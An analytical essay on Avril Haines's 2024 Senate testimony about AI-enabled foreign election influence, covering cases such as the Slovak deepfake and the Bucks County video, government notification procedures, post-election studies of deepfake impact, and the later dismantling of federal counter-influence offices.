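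Haines said that the government had "never been better prepared" to protect an election, but that the threat was growing more complicated for three reasons. More foreign groups wanted to influence American elections, more commercial firms would do the work for them, and new technology, particularly generative AI, made that work easier.

Haines said AI lets an influence operation produce authentic-looking messages faster and in greater numbers, and adapt them to different languages and cultures. It also lowers the cost of fairly sophisticated work, so more groups can afford it. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people in St. Petersburg to pose online as Americans and others. A small team with a language model could now write as many posts, with fewer of the mistakes that show the writer is foreign.

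She added that AI makes it harder to trace an operation to its source. She did not explain why, but investigators often connect fake accounts by their repeated phrases or clumsy translations, and a model can vary the phrasing and correct the translations.

In the Senate transcript, Haines says that AI is "reducing the number" of such operations, the opposite of what she meant. Her office's version, *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI* (Haines, 2024), corrects "number" to "cost" and is the better one to quote.

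Senator Cornyn doubted that AI changed much. He said campaigns had never been "exemplars of truth telling", and he did not think it mattered whether a falsehood came from an algorithm or a person. He was right that the damage is the same, but Haines's argument was mostly about how many lies a government had the means to tell, and to how many audiences.

Her main example was Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, someone released a fake recording in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote with a journalist. Experts soon found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary for 48 hours before the polls open, so news organizations and officials struggled to expose the fake. Haines said the candidate "ended up losing in a very close election".

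She did not say who had made the recording or that it caused the defeat, but listeners could easily have concluded that it did. The candidate was Michal Šimečka, whose party finished about five percentage points behind the winner. That is not especially close, and Haines (2024) called it only "close" in the written version of her statement. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik argued in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype* (2024) that attention to the recording had obscured other reasons for the result, including politicians' own falsehoods and widespread distrust of institutions.

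### Russia, China and Iran

Haines called Russia the most active foreign threat to American elections. She said it wanted to weaken trust in democratic institutions, deepen social divisions and reduce Western support for Ukraine. She said Iran was becoming more aggressive. In 2020 it had sent voters threatening emails under a false name and distributed a video suggesting that people could cast fraudulent ballots from overseas.

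In her opening statement, China was the only one of the three that she described as using generative AI. She told Senator James Lankford that China's methods around the world included making deepfakes, financing its preferred candidates, collecting polling data to choose targets, and having its military take over social media accounts.

But Haines said she had no information that China would be more active in the presidential race than it had been in 2020. The agencies judged that China had not tried to change the result that year, mainly because it feared the consequences of being caught. Two months before she spoke, the agencies had written that China might try to influence the 2024 elections "at some level", Time reported. The two statements are compatible, since Haines said Beijing was still promoting friendly politicians at every level of government.

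Much of what she described did not depend on AI. When Warner mentioned reports that foreign governments were hiring unwitting freelancers and celebrities through gig-work sites, she replied that commercial firms were involved in manipulating information in at least 48 countries in 2020. She said these firms were often quicker and more skillful than the intelligence services that hired them.

### Checking a fake and telling the public

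A group of specialists inside the intelligence community checked suspicious images, recordings and videos related to the election. Its tools included software from Semantic Forensics, a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The software looks for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face, as well as technical traces. State and local officials could ask for help through the FBI if they suspected that a piece of media was fake and either broke the law or came from abroad.

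Under a second procedure, the notification framework, officials from several agencies decided whom to tell when intelligence agencies collected information about a foreign operation aimed at an American election. They usually told only the target, but they could inform the public if doing so would make the operation less effective.

Senator Rubio asked what would happen, and who would inform the public, if a convincing fake video of a candidate appeared 72 hours before an election. When a hurricane approaches, he said, the National Hurricane Center puts meteorologists on the air, and people of both parties take precautions. CNN had reported that senior officials could not agree on who should speak when they rehearsed a similar case, in which a Chinese-made video showed a Senate candidate destroying ballots. Haines said she had not been at the exercise but understood that the report was inaccurate.

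"I could be the person," Haines told Rubio. When he pressed her, she said a state or local official might sometimes be better placed to speak first, with federal agencies following, and that the choice would depend on the notification framework. This is a sensible way to choose a credible messenger, but Rubio had asked for one the public would know in advance, and she did not name one.

Haines pointed to a success from that same day. A Russian-linked group known as Storm-1516 had circulated a video in which a supposed whistleblower claimed that the CIA was running a troll farm in Ukraine to interfere in the American election. The CIA had already called the video fake, and Haines told the senators that the claim was "patently false". But the CIA was denying a story about itself. Rubio was concerned about a case that would be harder for an intelligence agency, defending one candidate against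 a fake that the other candidate's supporters wanted to believe. Klepper and Tucker (2024) noted in *Senators grill top U.S. intelligence officials about how they'll stop AI-armed adversaries* that earlier federal warnings about disinformation had quickly led to disputes over surveillance and free speech.

Senator King called the notification framework a "bureaucratic nightmare" and said a warning in February about a November election would be useless. Haines replied that officials could reach a decision within 48 hours and were trying to shorten that. Even 48 hours would have been tight for the Slovak recording, which appeared only two days before the vote. Officials may also need time to trace a fake before they can decide, as Knapp told Cornyn.

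King and Rubio also disagreed about what the government should announce. King wanted it to reveal when a message came from a foreign government, whether or not the message was true, and let voters judge. He did not want it to be the "truth police". Rubio wanted officials to say that a video was fake even if they did not know who had made it. King's rule would keep intelligence agencies out of arguments between Americans, but it would not help with an anonymous deepfake released the weekend before an election. Rubio's rule would help in that case, but it would require officials to rule on the truth of campaign material.

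Haines agreed with each of them, but when Senator James Risch asked about false claims by Americans, she did not consider it her responsibility to correct the people making them. Risch was referring to 51 former intelligence officials who had said in 2020 that reports about Hunter Biden's laptop looked like a Russian operation. Haines said she was not sure she was "the best arbiter of what is true and false".

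That left out the best-known deepfake of the American campaign so far. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls, commissioned by an American political consultant, in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Easterly praised the state's attorney general and secretary of state for exposing the calls quickly, and said turnout had been higher than the secretary of state expected. Some people may still have stayed home, but state officials had handled the calls without the DNI.

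Senators were also unhappy with technology companies. Twenty companies had promised at a conference in Munich that February to label and remove deceptive AI content about elections, and Warner saw little sign that they were doing it. Haines said only that the companies were still building up their efforts and that Warner's pressure was helpful.

### What happened in 2024

Foreign governments used AI that year, much as Haines had predicted. In September her office said that Russia had produced more AI content about the election than any other foreign government, and that Iran had used AI to write posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. Officials told reporters, though, that AI was speeding up influence operations but had not transformed them. To do more damage, foreign governments would have to get around the safeguards in commercial AI tools or develop good models themselves,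 and then spread the results undetected, and they were behind on all of these.

Some of the most prominent Russian fakes needed no AI. On 24 October a video spread online that seemed to show a man tearing up ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. It appeared to be staged with an actor and props. The county said the same day that the ballots and envelopes were not genuine, and the next day Haines's office, the FBI and CISA attributed the video to Russia.

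This was close to the case officials had rehearsed, and they handled it the way Haines had described to Rubio, with a local authority speaking first and federal agencies following within 48 hours. It was easier than many cases would be because the county could compare the papers in the video with its own, a check that would not be possible for a recording of a candidate's private conversation.

In September federal prosecutors accused two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, of secretly channeling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by American commentators. The alleged scheme fits Haines's warning about commercial firms better than her warning about AI.

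Studies after the election found plenty of AI-made material but little sign that it had affected the outcome. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political uses of AI around the world in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024). Half of them were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. In *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), Sam Stockwell and colleagues at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had measurably changed the American result, but they said this was largely because data were lacking.

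To show that a deepfake changed votes, a researcher would have to know who saw it, who believed it, and how those people would otherwise have voted. Counting deepfakes doesn't provide any of this information. Some deepfakes may have changed a few votes in 2024 without anyone being able to detect it.

There is better evidence that AI can persuade voters by talking to them. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 candidates with a chatbot. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. The participants had agreed to talk with an AI, unlike people who come across a fake video, and the study measured stated preferences rather than votes. Still, an operation that could hold thousands of such conversations would worry Haines for the reasons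 she gave in May, scale and tailoring.

### After Haines left

The Trump administration dismantled much of the system she had described. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence, and CISA placed staff who had worked on election disinformation on leave. In August Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center and move its core functions elsewhere, as part of a plan to cut her office by more than 40 percent. Her office called the center redundant and said the previous administration had used it to justify suppressing free speech. Rubio had raised a similar concern in 2024, when he asked how to protect the credibility of whoever issued the warnings.

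In the next national election, the November 2026 midterms, American campaigns themselves used many AI-made advertisements, Nieman Lab reported that month. That does not show that the ads changed any votes.

Haines foresaw that AI would make political deception cheap, but she warned about foreigners because foreign threats were her job. Neither the notification framework nor her answer to Risch offered any protection against an American campaign that fabricated statements by its opponent.
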